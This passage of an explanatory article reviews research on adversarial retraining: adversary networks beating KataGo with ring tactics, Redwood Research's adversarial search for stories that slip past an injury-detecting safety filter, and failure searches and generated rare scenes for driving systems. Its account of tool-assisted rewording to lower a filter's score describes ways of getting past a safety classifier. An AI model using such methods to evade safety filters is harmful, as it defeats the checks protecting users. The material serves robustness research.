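People see all these rings as the same trick, and Tseng and colleagues expect that anyone who can beat one can beat them all. But retraining the network on some rings doesn't reliably fix its errors on others, so for the network they are many kinds of corner case. Wu lists some of the ways rings differ, such as their size, the spaces they enclose, the strength of the group inside, and whether there is another ring within the ring. These features combine into an enormous number of situations. An attacker that finds one winning situation gains little by searching for others, so the many games it supplies in each round vary little.

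Retraining also weakened the network. At 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of its games against the undefended network it had started from, a difference of about 115 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. According to an estimate on KataGo's training site, doubling a computer's speed adds 150 to 250 points, so retraining weakened the network less than halving the computer's speed would. The attackers' games may not explain all of the decline, because Tseng and colleagues also switched off several of KataGo's usual training techniques to simplify the experiment.

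### Changing the architecture

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might assess a group's safety with a local rule that fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. With 32,768 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

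The transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits even to the original attacker, which had never played against it. An adapted version of that attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. In this case, adapting the attacker took nearly three-quarters as much computation as training the transformer, about 409 GPU-days compared with 563. A GPU-day is one day's work by an Nvidia V100 processor.

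*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports better results from a mixture of the two designs, which cut an existing ring attacker's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But KataGo's retrained networks also did well against existing attackers before losing to new ones. The paper leaves designing other attacks to future research, so its figure can't be compared with those for newly trained attackers.

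### What the next failure costs

If the failures don't run out, a developer can still ask whether they are becoming harder to find. Tseng and colleagues define a measure of this. For a chosen win rate w,

training-compute robustness = min over attackers that win at least a share w of games of (computation needed to train the attacker).

Experiments can give only an upper limit on the compute needed to train a successful attacker, because nobody can try every possible attacker. If one succeeds after 300 GPU-days, that is enough compute, but if one fails after 3,000, another training method or a luckier start might still succeed sooner. Attackers can also improve suddenly during training. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked against high search.

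The compute needed to attack KataGo didn't rise steadily as the program received more adversarial training. Training the original attacker from scratch took 2,223 GPU-days. Adapting it to KataGo's May 2023 network took about 1,155 more and gave a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits. The next attacker started from that adapted version and took 1,098 GPU-days to reach 65% against the December network. The attacker with the bigger ring started from the same version but took only 293 GPU-days to reach 75% against the May 2024 network, which had received the most adversarial training of the three. Tseng and colleagues think the attacker used against the December network was slow because its training schedule was long and it happened to find a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve.

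*Beyond the Board* says that new attacks need more computation than the attack on the undefended network. That is true of these three if the total includes all the earlier training they built on. But anyone who already has an earlier attacker needs only enough computation to adapt it, and the last adaptation used 0.7% as much as KataGo's training.

Results for the nine-round network were also mixed, with retraining greatly increasing the compute needed for an attack only when KataGo had time to search. At 256 visits, an attacker won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training, which is less than the original attacker needed to learn to beat the undefended network. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4% after 1,401 GPU-days.

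Over the nine rounds, retraining the network took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Because retraining against a known attack takes so little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a robust program. The obstacle is the compute needed to collect them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search method called MADRID that uses less compute. It looks for situations in which a game-playing program fails, and it doesn't need to train an attacker to find them. Such a search would help KataGo only if it found many different kinds of ring.

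KataGo has since adopted larger networks. Its training site lists a new series from May 2024 and still stronger networks from March and April 2026. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the May 2024 series because of the extra engineering involved. There is no mention of the ring weakness in the site's log. Greater strength alone isn't evidence that the weakness has been fixed, since the networks that lost to these attackers were already superhuman.

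### A filter for injuries in stories

A program can check whether an attack in Go has succeeded, but many other tasks need a person to judge, which slows both searching and retraining. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied one such task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. A classifier then scores how likely that sentence is to describe a character being injured, and the system discards the sentence if the score exceeds a threshold. A failure is a sentence that describes an injury but is not discarded.

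Contractors labelled 166,210 passages, most of them built from fan fiction, and about 10% contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues trained a first classifier on these passages, then searched for failures in three rounds.

In the first round, contractors wrote passages by hand while a web page showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if they believed it contained an injury and the score was below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the program kept the paraphrases that the classifier still misclassified. In the third, contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training passages.

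Contractors then labelled all of these passages and judged only 46% of the handwritten ones, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted ones to be injurious. The rest were not the failures the search was meant to find. A fuzzer that kept the intended label would have trained the classifier on thousands of wrong labels. Ziegler and colleagues also trained every version of the classifier on the same number of passages, removing an old one for each new one, so any gain came from the kind of example rather than the number.

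### A very low threshold

A classifier normally labels a passage injurious if it puts the probability of injury above 50%. Ziegler and colleagues lowered this threshold to about 0.2% without a significant loss of quality, as judged by people comparing the surviving sentences with unfiltered ones. At that setting, the classifier wrongly rejects about a quarter of harmless passages. This matters little for a language model, which can write another sentence, but a self-driving car can't replace the street it is on.

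They then tested the classifiers on 100,033 new passages drawn at random, 2,447 of which contained an injury. The classifier from before the three rounds and the final one each missed two of these. Most of the reliability therefore came from the low threshold, and they could not tell from this test whether retraining had added any. With only two misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. They would need a test set more than ten times as large to distinguish even a halving of the miss rate from chance.

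### Twice as long to find a failure

Because misses on ordinary passages were rare, Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the first classifier to 26 for the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, a factor of 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

The final classifier resisted most passages that contractors had written against the earlier ones. Passages written against the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that the earlier classifiers already had most of the remaining weaknesses, as with the gift attack in Go. The final classifier's failures also seemed milder, such as an ending that only hints at an earlier death, but the evidence for this is one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier.

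In September 2022, Redwood Research reassessed the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* and described the tone of its first announcement as too positive. Retraining had not reduced the rate of failures on random passages, and it had not removed the blatant ones. Using the tool, a team member took about 40 minutes to produce a passage containing "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the passage through. The example shows that the classifier could miss an injury obvious to any reader, but it is weak evidence about failures in normal use, because the rest of the passage is so odd that the language model would hardly ever write it.

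The reassessment also casts doubt on the doubled search time. Redwood suspects that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of passages written with its tools and rate them as more likely to be injurious, without getting better at recognising injuries. In a further check that supports this suspicion, the classifier still rated more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted passages as harmless at the normal 50% threshold, although contractors had judged most of them injurious.

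Redwood blames its own method for much of this. The classifier was small. The instructions told contractors to push the score as low as they could, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on blatant ones like the exploding eyes. The team also updated the classifier only once during the tool-assisted round, so contractors could keep using the same simple tactics. Redwood therefore doesn't take the project as evidence that adversarial training fails in general. It planned to continue with simpler tasks in which a program can check the answers and the model can be updated often.

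The KataGo experiments had both automatic checking and nine rounds of updates, and new attackers still won, which suggests that more frequent updates alone would not have been enough. But the attackers in Go also kept to a single tactic in each round, so neither project tested retraining on a wide variety of serious failures.

### When a higher cost is enough

In both projects, retraining fixed most of the failures that the researchers had found and often made new ones harder to find, but it never showed that none were left. That may be good enough for some uses. Locks and passwords also only make breaking in harder, and a person who gains little from a failure won't put much effort into finding one. Tseng and colleagues treat how hard a program is to attack as one form of robustness. They also set a stricter standard, which none of their networks meets, that a program must not make losing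 mistakes that a person would avoid.

The case for relying on the computation needed to find attacks is strongest if developers notice attacks and can retrain soon afterwards. An attacker then has to find a new attack each time, which took far more computation in the nine rounds than the repairs did. The delay before retraining is acceptable for a Go program, which may lose a few games in the meantime, but not for a system whose first failure could kill someone. Ziegler and colleagues had such systems in mind when they chose their task.

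Making failures harder to find also protects less if others can copy the discovery. Finding the ring trick took thousands of GPU-days, but a Go expert can now use it without any computation. And doubling the search time helps little when the search is short. Finding a thousand failures of the injury filter would take contractors with the tool about 430 hours instead of 220, which might discourage a bored user but not a company.

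Most corner cases, such as a mattress falling onto a motorway, happen without an attacker. The time a skilled searcher needs to find a failure is a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. Redwood's contractors took twice as long to fool the final injury filter, yet it missed as many injuries in random passages as before. Random sampling is a better guide, but it takes a lot of labelling. The contractors had to label about 50,000 random passages for each injury the filter missed.

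## Searching driving simulators for failures

Searching for failures of the injury filter was slow because people had to judge every passage. A driving simulator removes that step because it labels every object it places. A developer can also vary one factor at a time. If a detector finds a car at noon but misses the same car in the same place at dusk, the change in light caused the miss.

### Error tables

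Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, designed a search that uses these advantages. Their generator is simpler than a full simulator. It pastes pictures of up to three cars onto a picture of a road, using 36 car models and 35 backgrounds. Fourteen numbers describe each image's properties, including the background, the position of each car, the brightness and the contrast.

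The program chooses the fourteen numbers, renders the image and runs a detector that draws a box around each car. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box closely enough. For each image, the program calculates

precision = correct boxes / all boxes drawn
recall = cars found / all cars present.

If either is below 0.75, the image counts as a failure, which Dreossi and colleagues call a counterexample. The program saves the image for retraining and adds a row to an error table, which records features such as the car model, background, brightness and position.

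The program then uses the table to guide its search, looking for recurring combinations of features like car model and background. In one set of 500 failures, 13 showed a white car from behind on a forest road while the other cars faced the camera. Dreossi and colleagues concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. But the table lists only failures. If 2.6% of all generated images also show this combination, the detector fails on it no more often than average, so a developer should also count how often it appears in images the detector gets right.

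For numerical features like brightness, the program finds the direction in which the failures vary most. Dreossi and colleagues give two opposite interpretations of a feature with a large value in this direction. They first explain that the feature hardly matters, because the detector fails whatever the feature's setting, but later take the large value as a sign that the detector is sensitive to the feature.

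The table still made the search more productive. When the program sampled mainly the cars and backgrounds common among earlier failures, it found 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random sampling. But a Halton sequence, which spreads samples evenly, found 287 without any table.

To compare this approach with ordinary augmentation, they trained a detector on 1,500 generated images. It reached about 98% precision and recall on an ordinary test set from the same generator. They then retrained it with either altered copies of the training images or 750 counterexamples. The table gives averages over five test sets of held-out counterexamples.

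| Images used in retraining | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 60.0% | 71.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 64.9% | 76.2% |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| Counterexamples from a Halton sequence | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| Counterexamples from an adaptive search | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Counterexamples chosen to differ from one another | 75.0% | 86.0% |

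Ordinary augmentation raised precision by about 5 points, and counterexamples raised it by 14 to 16. Some of that advantage may have come from adding new scenes, since ordinary augmentation only alters copies of existing ones. Retraining on 750 new scenes chosen at random, whether or not the detector failed on them, would have separated the effect of new scenes from the effect of selecting failures. The training and test images also share cars and backgrounds, so the gains may not carry over to real photographs.

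Dreossi and colleagues repeated the search and retraining three times. Finding enough failures took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they abandoned a fourth round after more than 50 hours. The effort needed to attack KataGo did not rise this steadily, perhaps because Go offers far more varied situations than 36 cars on 35 backgrounds. Precision on the ordinary test set rose from 98.5% to 99.7%. However, the best third-round detector did slightly worse on the first round's failures than the best second-round detector.

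### Driving by the network's eyes

Dreossi and colleagues count every missed car as a failure, even if the miss doesn't affect the driving. In *A-Eye*, two people share control of a car in the simulator CARLA to pick out only the dangerous mistakes. One sees only the output of a segmentation network, which colours each pixel by its predicted class, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. The other sees the true scene and brakes or steers if the car is about to do something dangerous. The program then saves the preceding three seconds as a corner case.

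The second driver would rarely need to intervene with a good network, so the team stopped training after five passes through the data. At that point, the network could recognise the road and nearby traffic but did poorly on distant objects, and the second driver intervened about every 3.3 km. However, a half-trained network may make different mistakes from a fully trained one.

To test whether training on the recordings improves the finished network, the team replaced 1,500 ordinary frames with 1,500 frames from 50 corner cases involving pedestrians. They also prepared a set with about as many pedestrian pixels but no corner cases, and trained a new network on each set for 200 passes. The table shows the overlap between predicted and true pedestrian pixels, as a share of all pixels in either group.

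| Training set | 21 new corner cases | 21 ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 49.4% |
| More pedestrians | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| Corner cases | 56.8% | 53.8% |

Most of the 10.8-point gain on corner cases came from training the network on more pedestrians. Using corner cases instead of ordinary pedestrian scenes raised performance by 2.8 points in dangerous situations but lowered it by 2.0 points in ordinary ones. The text of *A-Eye* reports a gain of 2.19% and no benefit from extra pedestrians, but these statements match the average over all object classes, not the results for pedestrians.

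The two drivers then drove with each finished network without knowing which was which. They recorded 13 corner cases in 121 km with the original network, 21 in 163 km with the one trained on more pedestrians, and 11 in 153 km with the one trained on corner cases. The lower rate after training on corner cases is encouraging, but with so few events, the difference from the original network could easily be chance.

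### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

A driving model can crash into a vehicle it has detected. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) found that DiffusionDrive, a network that plans a path directly from camera images, had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its simulated collisions. A search for such failures has to vary how other road users behave as well as how they look.

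In *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained a network to drive a nearby vehicle into the car under test. They simulated a motorway on which vehicles behaved as in recorded driving data, and let the network control the vehicle nearest the car under test. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to rewards. The reward was +1 if the network's vehicle hit the car under test, −1 if it hit other traffic, and 0 otherwise. At each moment the network estimated the total future reward for each of 33 possible actions, such as braking or changing lanes, and chose the action with the highest estimate.

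The crash frequency rose from about one in a million to 28.6%. Sun and colleagues call this a roughly three-million-fold increase, but from their figures the increase works out to about 290,000-fold. The same traffic also caused crashes in 10% of runs against a driving program it had not trained against, so some of what it learned was not specific to the first program.

But in most of these crashes, another vehicle drove into a car that was going straight. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a second version that could choose only actions recorded in similar situations. Its crashes came from sudden cut-ins and from two vehicles moving into the same lane at once. These crashes exposed a flaw in the car under test, which had little ability to avoid a side collision while changing lanes. Sun and colleagues did not retrain the car, and they note that some of the crashes were inevitable.

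A scenario can be unrealistic even if real drivers sometimes take each action in it. If a vehicle makes three independent choices in a row, each of which real drivers make once in 100 such moments, the sequence would occur about once in a million.

### Working back to real frequencies

Rare-event sampling, also called importance sampling, keeps track of how unlikely each scenario is. The developer makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator, then gives each crash less weight to compensate. If P(x) is the probability of scenario x in natural traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic, the estimated crash rate over n tests is

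(1/n) × sum of P(x)/q(x) over the tests that end in a crash.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs naturally in one encounter out of 10,000, and a car crashes in 5% of such cut-ins. The simulator makes these cut-ins a thousand times more common, or one encounter in ten. In 1,000 encounters, the car meets about 100 cut-ins and crashes five times. Each crash counts as 0.001 to correct for the added cut-ins, so the estimated crash rate is 0.005/1,000, or one in 200,000, which matches the natural rate. In natural traffic, it would take about a million encounters to produce five crashes.

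In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to make this estimate as efficient as possible. Most vehicles behave naturally, while a network sets the probability that a selected vehicle makes a dangerous move. Such a network would normally learn very little because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, a problem called the curse of rarity. They therefore deleted the uneventful moments from the training records and joined up the rest. In a simpler task where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned the task, whereas one trained on the full records made no progress.

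In a basic test on a two-lane motorway, the car under test crashed in about one out of 6.3 million 400-metre runs in natural traffic. In the altered traffic it crashed in one run out of 312, and the weighted estimate agreed with the natural rate. Reaching the chosen precision took about 91,000 runs in altered traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

A developer could also use the weights to choose crashes for retraining, starting with those that contribute most to T, the rate of corner-case failures before retraining, instead of those the search finds most easily. But the estimate is only as good as the traffic model behind P(x). If no vehicle in the model drops a ladder, crashes caused by dropped ladders have an estimated probability of zero. Feng and colleagues varied mainly the roads and the surrounding vehicles, and left conditions such as weather to later extensions.

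### Training the driver against the attack

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) combined the search with retraining in *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training), where each new attack targets the driving program as it currently behaves. They used 500 nine-second traffic scenes from a Waymo dataset, 400 for training and 100 for testing.

For each training scene, a motion-prediction network proposes 32 paths that another vehicle might take. The program compares each path with the driver's last five attempts at the scene and calculates

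score = probability of the path × probability that it hits the driver.

Suppose another car has a 1% chance of taking a path that hits the driver in all five attempts, and a 20% chance of cutting in along a path that hits the driver in three. If the attempts count equally, each path's score is its probability multiplied by the share of attempts that end in a collision. The scores are 0.01 and 0.12, so the program chooses the cut-in. The driver then trains against it by reinforcement learning. Finding an attack takes about three seconds, compared with two and a half minutes for STRIVE, an earlier method, so the program can generate new attacks throughout training.

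The table compares four ways of training. Scripted attacks follow hand-written rules. Attacks prepared in advance target the path driven in the original recording.

| Training traffic | Crashes, replayed traffic | Route completed, replayed traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.89% | 72.91% | 43.33% | 63.48% |
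| Scripted attacks | 15.61% | 62.42% | 30.31% | 56.68% |
| Attacks prepared in advance | 17.15% | 68.89% | 36.96% | 63.48% |
| CAT | 13.43% | 72.47% | 28.15% | 67.62% |

CAT cut crashes by about a third in both replayed and adversarial traffic. The result in replayed traffic is the better evidence, because CAT itself generated the adversarial traffic. Training on scripted attacks also reduced crashes but made the driver overcautious. In replayed traffic, it completed ten percentage points less of the route, so some of the drop in crashes may be because it drove less.

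Even the best driver crashed in 13% of the replayed test scenes, although the recorded vehicles it replaced had passed through them without a collision. Some of these crashes may be artefacts, since replayed vehicles can't brake or swerve when the driver does something unexpected. But the starting point was clearly poor, and a system that rarely crashes might gain less from the same training.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

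A search rewarded only for collisions can produce crashes that the driver cannot avoid. If every action leads to the same crash, the driver gets the same penalty for each and cannot learn which is better. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Attacks to Curricula* that such scenarios can make a driver overcautious or cause training to collapse.

Mei and colleagues let a rule-based expert drive through the generated scenarios, then trained the generator to prefer attacks that the expert could survive. The number of unsolvable scenarios fell from 606 (about 4% of the total) to 20 (0.13%). The remaining scenarios came just as close to a collision, with the average minimum time to collision (the time until impact if both vehicles kept their speed and direction) staying at about 0.58 seconds.

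The original 4% share of unsolvable scenarios would grow in training, as the share of wrong labels does in fuzzing, because the program favours scenarios the driver is likely to fail. If the driver handled 90% of the solvable scenarios, and the program predicted every outcome correctly and chose only those the driver would fail, about 29% of the training scenarios would be unsolvable. With the improved generator, about 1% would be. Mei and colleagues report that their full method needs up to 40.6% fewer training steps than a baseline and lowers the collision rate in both normal and adversarial traffic.

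"Solvable" here means that one expert survived, and this expert had information that the driver lacked. Seyam and colleagues instead use a geometric test, which holds the attacker's path fixed and looks for a drivable escape that keeps the car at least four metres away, allowing one second to react. They discarded the 15% of attacks for which they found no such escape. For the rest, they use the escape as the correct answer in retraining.

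Both tests depend on when the scenario begins. A crash may be unavoidable one second before impact but easy to avoid five seconds earlier by slowing down near a blind junction. Developers who discard such a crash may lose a useful training example for defensive driving. They could instead start the scenario earlier and check again.

### From the simulator to the road

Rendered images lack some of the detail of camera images, simulated drivers may react differently from people, and a simulator may not reproduce the response delays of a real car's brakes and sensors.

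Developers can check whether a network has only learned the quirks of one image generator by testing it on images made another way. Seyam and colleagues rendered their training scenes with a video generator and tested on NeuroNCAP, which stages collisions in streets reconstructed from camera footage and moves the car according to the planner's output. Retraining on only 50 generated scenes mixed with ordinary recordings reduced the collision rate from 37.5% to 19.2% for the planner DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for another planner, SparseDrive. Normal driving was largely unaffected. The gains carried over to images made by a different method, although the training and test scenes came from the same collection of recorded drives.

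These 50 scenes transferred less well between planners. The search for them used a copy of each planner's own decision-making network, so each set targeted one planner's weaknesses. When DiffusionDrive trained on SparseDrive's scenes, its collision rate fell by 6.7 points instead of 18.3. A developer who changes the planner may have to repeat the search, which took about 30 hours of processor time per planner, plus 70 hours to render the scenes.

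*CriticalScenes* (2026) also used NeuroNCAP to test planners retrained on scenes from a different environment. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, but the rate for a third planner, UniAD, barely changed, from 66.7% to 65.2%. SparseDrive's collision rate before retraining differed between the two studies, so their results aren't directly comparable.

UniAD had improved greatly in open-loop testing, which compares a planned path with a recorded one without having the car follow the plan. SparseDrive's planned paths moved further from the recorded ones, although its collisions nearly halved. A developer relying on open-loop scores could therefore have kept the wrong retrained planner.

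The crash rates in all these retraining experiments come from simulation, and Zhang and colleagues claim only that their results show "promise" for real driving. Feng and colleagues tested a real Lincoln running open-source driving software on two test tracks. As the car drove, a simulator surrounded it with virtual vehicles, so the tests included real steering, braking and delays, but the car did not have to recognise real traffic. Estimating its crash rate took 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one, whereas natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. Feng and colleagues left training on the generated near misses to future work.

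## Generating video of rare road scenes

A truck hauling large trees looks more like a clump of trees than a vehicle from behind, because the branches hide almost all of its body. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. To put one in a simulator, someone would have to build a detailed model of it. Cheng and colleagues instead used a driving world model to generate video of one. This kind of generative model produces what a car's cameras would record as the car and the traffic around it move. Waymo has also built a driving world model.

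### From a handful of clips to 500

Cheng and colleagues trained their world model on about 40,000 ten-second clips of real driving, starting from a general text-to-video model. To request an object, a developer gives the model a three-dimensional box, a category, a picture and a text description. The researchers found that training on general driving data alone didn't make the model draw rare objects reliably on request.

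They therefore trained it further on a set in which half the clips showed the rare truck and half showed ordinary driving. With so few rare clips, adjusting all the weights could have made the model worse at everything else. They used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction. If W is a layer's matrix of weights, the adapted layer uses

W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, B might have eight columns and A eight rows, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A few hundred training steps were enough.

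The adapted model generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks. Cheng and colleagues then trained one detector on 50,000 real clips and another on the same clips plus the generated ones. The table's last column gives mean average precision, which averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall and then over the object classes.

| Training data | Recall on tree-hauling trucks | Mean average precision, ordinary test set |
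|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real and 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The rare test set contains only 99 labelled boxes. One detector found 1 of them and the other found 69. The cameras record ten frames per second, so one ten-second clip of one truck could supply all 99. Cheng and colleagues don't say how many trucks or clips the boxes come from, or whether the generator had trained on the same clips. If it had, the generated trucks may be copies of those in the test.

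The experiment also didn't test the easy alternative of repeating the few real clips many times in the detector's training data. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that found every truck but also labelled every roadside tree as one would have perfect recall, although its score on the ordinary test set would probably have dropped.

The rise from one box to 69 is still too large to be luck on those trucks. But a kind of vehicle that appears less than once in 50,000 hours accounts for a tiny share of all failures, so the method matters only if developers can repeat it for many kinds. Computing time is a modest obstacle. At medium resolution, the fastest version of the model generates 2.3 frames per second for six cameras on eight A100 processors, so 500 clips would take about six hours. The size of the training set could be a bigger problem. A hundred kinds at 500 clips each would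 add as many generated clips as there were real ones, and Cheng and colleagues tested only one kind.

### Conditions that double as labels

The truck's box is one of the generator's conditions, the inputs that specify what to draw. Cheng and colleagues also use text for the weather and time of day, numbers for each camera's lens, position and direction, a trajectory for the car's own movement, and an overhead map for the road layout. Each nearby object has a box that moves from frame to frame.

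Small networks turn the conditions into lists of numbers called tokens. As the generator removes noise from the video, it uses cross-attention, which computes how relevant each token is to each patch of the picture and adds a weighted sum of the tokens to that patch. During training, the generator reconstructs a real clip that the conditions describe, so using the conditions lowers the loss. A developer can later supply conditions that no recording contains, such as the same street with a truck in another lane.

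The trajectory usually consists of small movements between frames. *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes a family of NVIDIA models that generate text, images, video, sound and actions, writes each movement as

ΔT_t = T_(t−1)⁻¹ · T_t,

where T_t is a matrix holding the car's position and orientation at frame t. A car that drives straight at 10 metres per second and records ten frames per second has the same ΔT at every frame, a shift of one metre forwards.

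Many generators receive the map and boxes redrawn from the car's viewpoint at every frame. *HelloWorld* (2026) points out that this layout already contains part of the car's movement, which makes it harder to change the driving and the scene independently. Its model takes the trajectory and the layout as separate inputs and was also trained with either one missing.

Conditions save labelling because the box that specifies where the generator draws a truck can also serve as the detector's training label. The camera data convert the box into a position in each image, so one box supplies a label for every camera and frame. A point X metres to the right of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears f · X/Z pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a truck 2.5 metres wide spans 125 pixels at a distance of 20 metres and about 63 pixels at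 40 metres.

These labels are correct only if the generator follows its conditions. Cheng and colleagues cropped the requested boxes from generated videos and asked a vision-language model about their contents. The model recognised the requested category in 90.6% of the crops, compared with 95.4% for real footage, but matched the object to the reference picture in only 62.7%, compared with 87.0% for real footage. The generator is thus better at producing any truck than at reproducing a particular one, which a rare case may require.

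### Adding the missing cameras to existing clips

Dashcams have recorded many rare events, but they film only the view ahead, so a driving network that uses several cameras can't readily train on these clips. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates the missing views.

The program first estimates from the video how the camera moved, in metres, and the distance to whatever each pixel shows. It uses that distance to calculate where the same point would appear in a side camera's view. A rear camera's view doesn't overlap with the front camera's, so the program uses earlier frames for it, since a parked car that is now behind was in front a moment ago. A video diffusion model then fills in everything the front camera never recorded. It generates one view at a time and uses finished neighbouring views as input for the next.

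Much of the generated video is invented. In scenes the generator had not trained on, the typical pixel error in the two forward side views was between a fifth and a quarter of the full brightness range. But the views fit together well. When a program matched points between them, 82% of the matches were consistent with the cameras' geometry, compared with 19% for the best of four earlier methods.

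This approach uses the recorded car's path as the correct answer for training. A badly drawn building has little effect on whether that path is still correct, but an invented car in the next lane could make a sensible lane change look like a mistake.

Liu and colleagues retrained Alpamayo R1, a network that plans a path from four camera views. The front view was real, the telephoto view was a crop of it, and the two side views were either real or generated. They tested the retrained network in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets and renders new images as the car moves. The table gives the overall driving score, where higher is better.

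| Data used in retraining | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random trajectories | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| The same, plus rare NVIDIA clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same, plus rare NVIDIA clips with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| The same, plus rare NVIDIA and Waymo clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |
| The same, plus rare NVIDIA and Waymo clips with real side views | 0.736 | 5.6% |

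Random trajectories account for 85% of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise. The rare clips with generated views added 0.032, about two-thirds of what the same clips added with real views. Retraining on the front view alone would have shown how much the generated views contributed.

The test was also small. Liu and colleagues report 53 events, but the collision rates of 11.1% and 5.6% would match two collisions and one collision, respectively, in about 18 cases.

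Adding Waymo's clips improved the scores for cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks but lowered the score for complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in content. The NVIDIA clips included 62 examples of police officers or workers directing traffic, but the Waymo clips had none. The score fell about as much when the side views were real rather than generated, so the generator was probably not the cause.

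All the clips in these retraining experiments came from vehicles that companies had equipped to collect driving data. Liu and colleagues show example videos for consumer dashcams, whose lenses vary and whose video is often heavily compressed, but give no retraining results for these cameras.

### Many scenes from one photograph

In *One Image is All You Need*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2026) generate each set of still images from only one photograph of the rare object. Their system, WMGen-v1, uses a vision-language model to describe the photograph's objects, layout and camera position in a fixed format. A language model then writes variations of this description with different weather, light or surroundings, and is instructed to keep them physically plausible. An image generator creates each new scene from the photograph and one of these variations.

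A description saying that a police car fills about 10% of the picture is too vague to serve as a label, so Zeng and colleagues used an existing detector, Grounding DINO, to find and label the objects in the generated images. This works less well if Grounding DINO also struggles with the rare object.

They tested the method on ROADWork, a collection of photographs of roadworks, by adding 280 generated images of four rare classes to 5,318 real ones. Mean average precision rose from 43.3% to 44.0% for the detector YOLO11s, or to 44.4% according to their class-by-class results, and from 36.0% to 42.5% for another detector, Faster R-CNN. Just having a language model rewrite the image generator's instructions raised Faster R-CNN to 39.8%, which is more than half of that gain.

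The gain for YOLO11s came from the four rare classes, which improved by an average of 5.5 points, while the other 13 lost an average of 0.3. The score for police officers rose from 10.6% to 19.9%, but the score for police vehicles fell from 27.6% to 25.8%, despite 100 new images of them.

A second test, on photographs of lakes, rivers and coasts, had a larger side effect. After Zeng and colleagues added 60 images of animals and floats, the same detector's average score rose from 46.9% to 50.2%. The whole rise came from those two classes, which appear in at most seven of the test images. Scores for the other nine classes fell by 1.5 points on average, and the score for swimmers fell from 35.9% to 20.7%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to confusion between similar small objects on the water. In a rescue or collision-avoidance system, missing more swimmers could easily outweigh finding more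 floats.

A YOLO11s detector trained only on generated images reached 42.7% on ROADWork, compared with 43.3% for one trained on real images. The number of generated images used isn't given, and the 280 listed images were meant to cover only four of the 17 classes averaged in these scores. The result doesn't show that developers could do without real photographs, because it depends on them indirectly, through the reference photographs and the data used to train the image generator and Grounding DINO.

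### Letting the detector's failures choose the scenes

In the work on trucks and roadworks, people decided which objects to generate. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, base the choice on the detector's current failures, much as Dreossi and colleagues did with error tables. They used nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and repeated these steps three times:

1. Test the detector on 150 validation scenes, and select the 75 with the lowest scores and up to four weak object categories in each.
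2. For each selected scene, find 16 training clips with a similar road layout and similar movement of the car.
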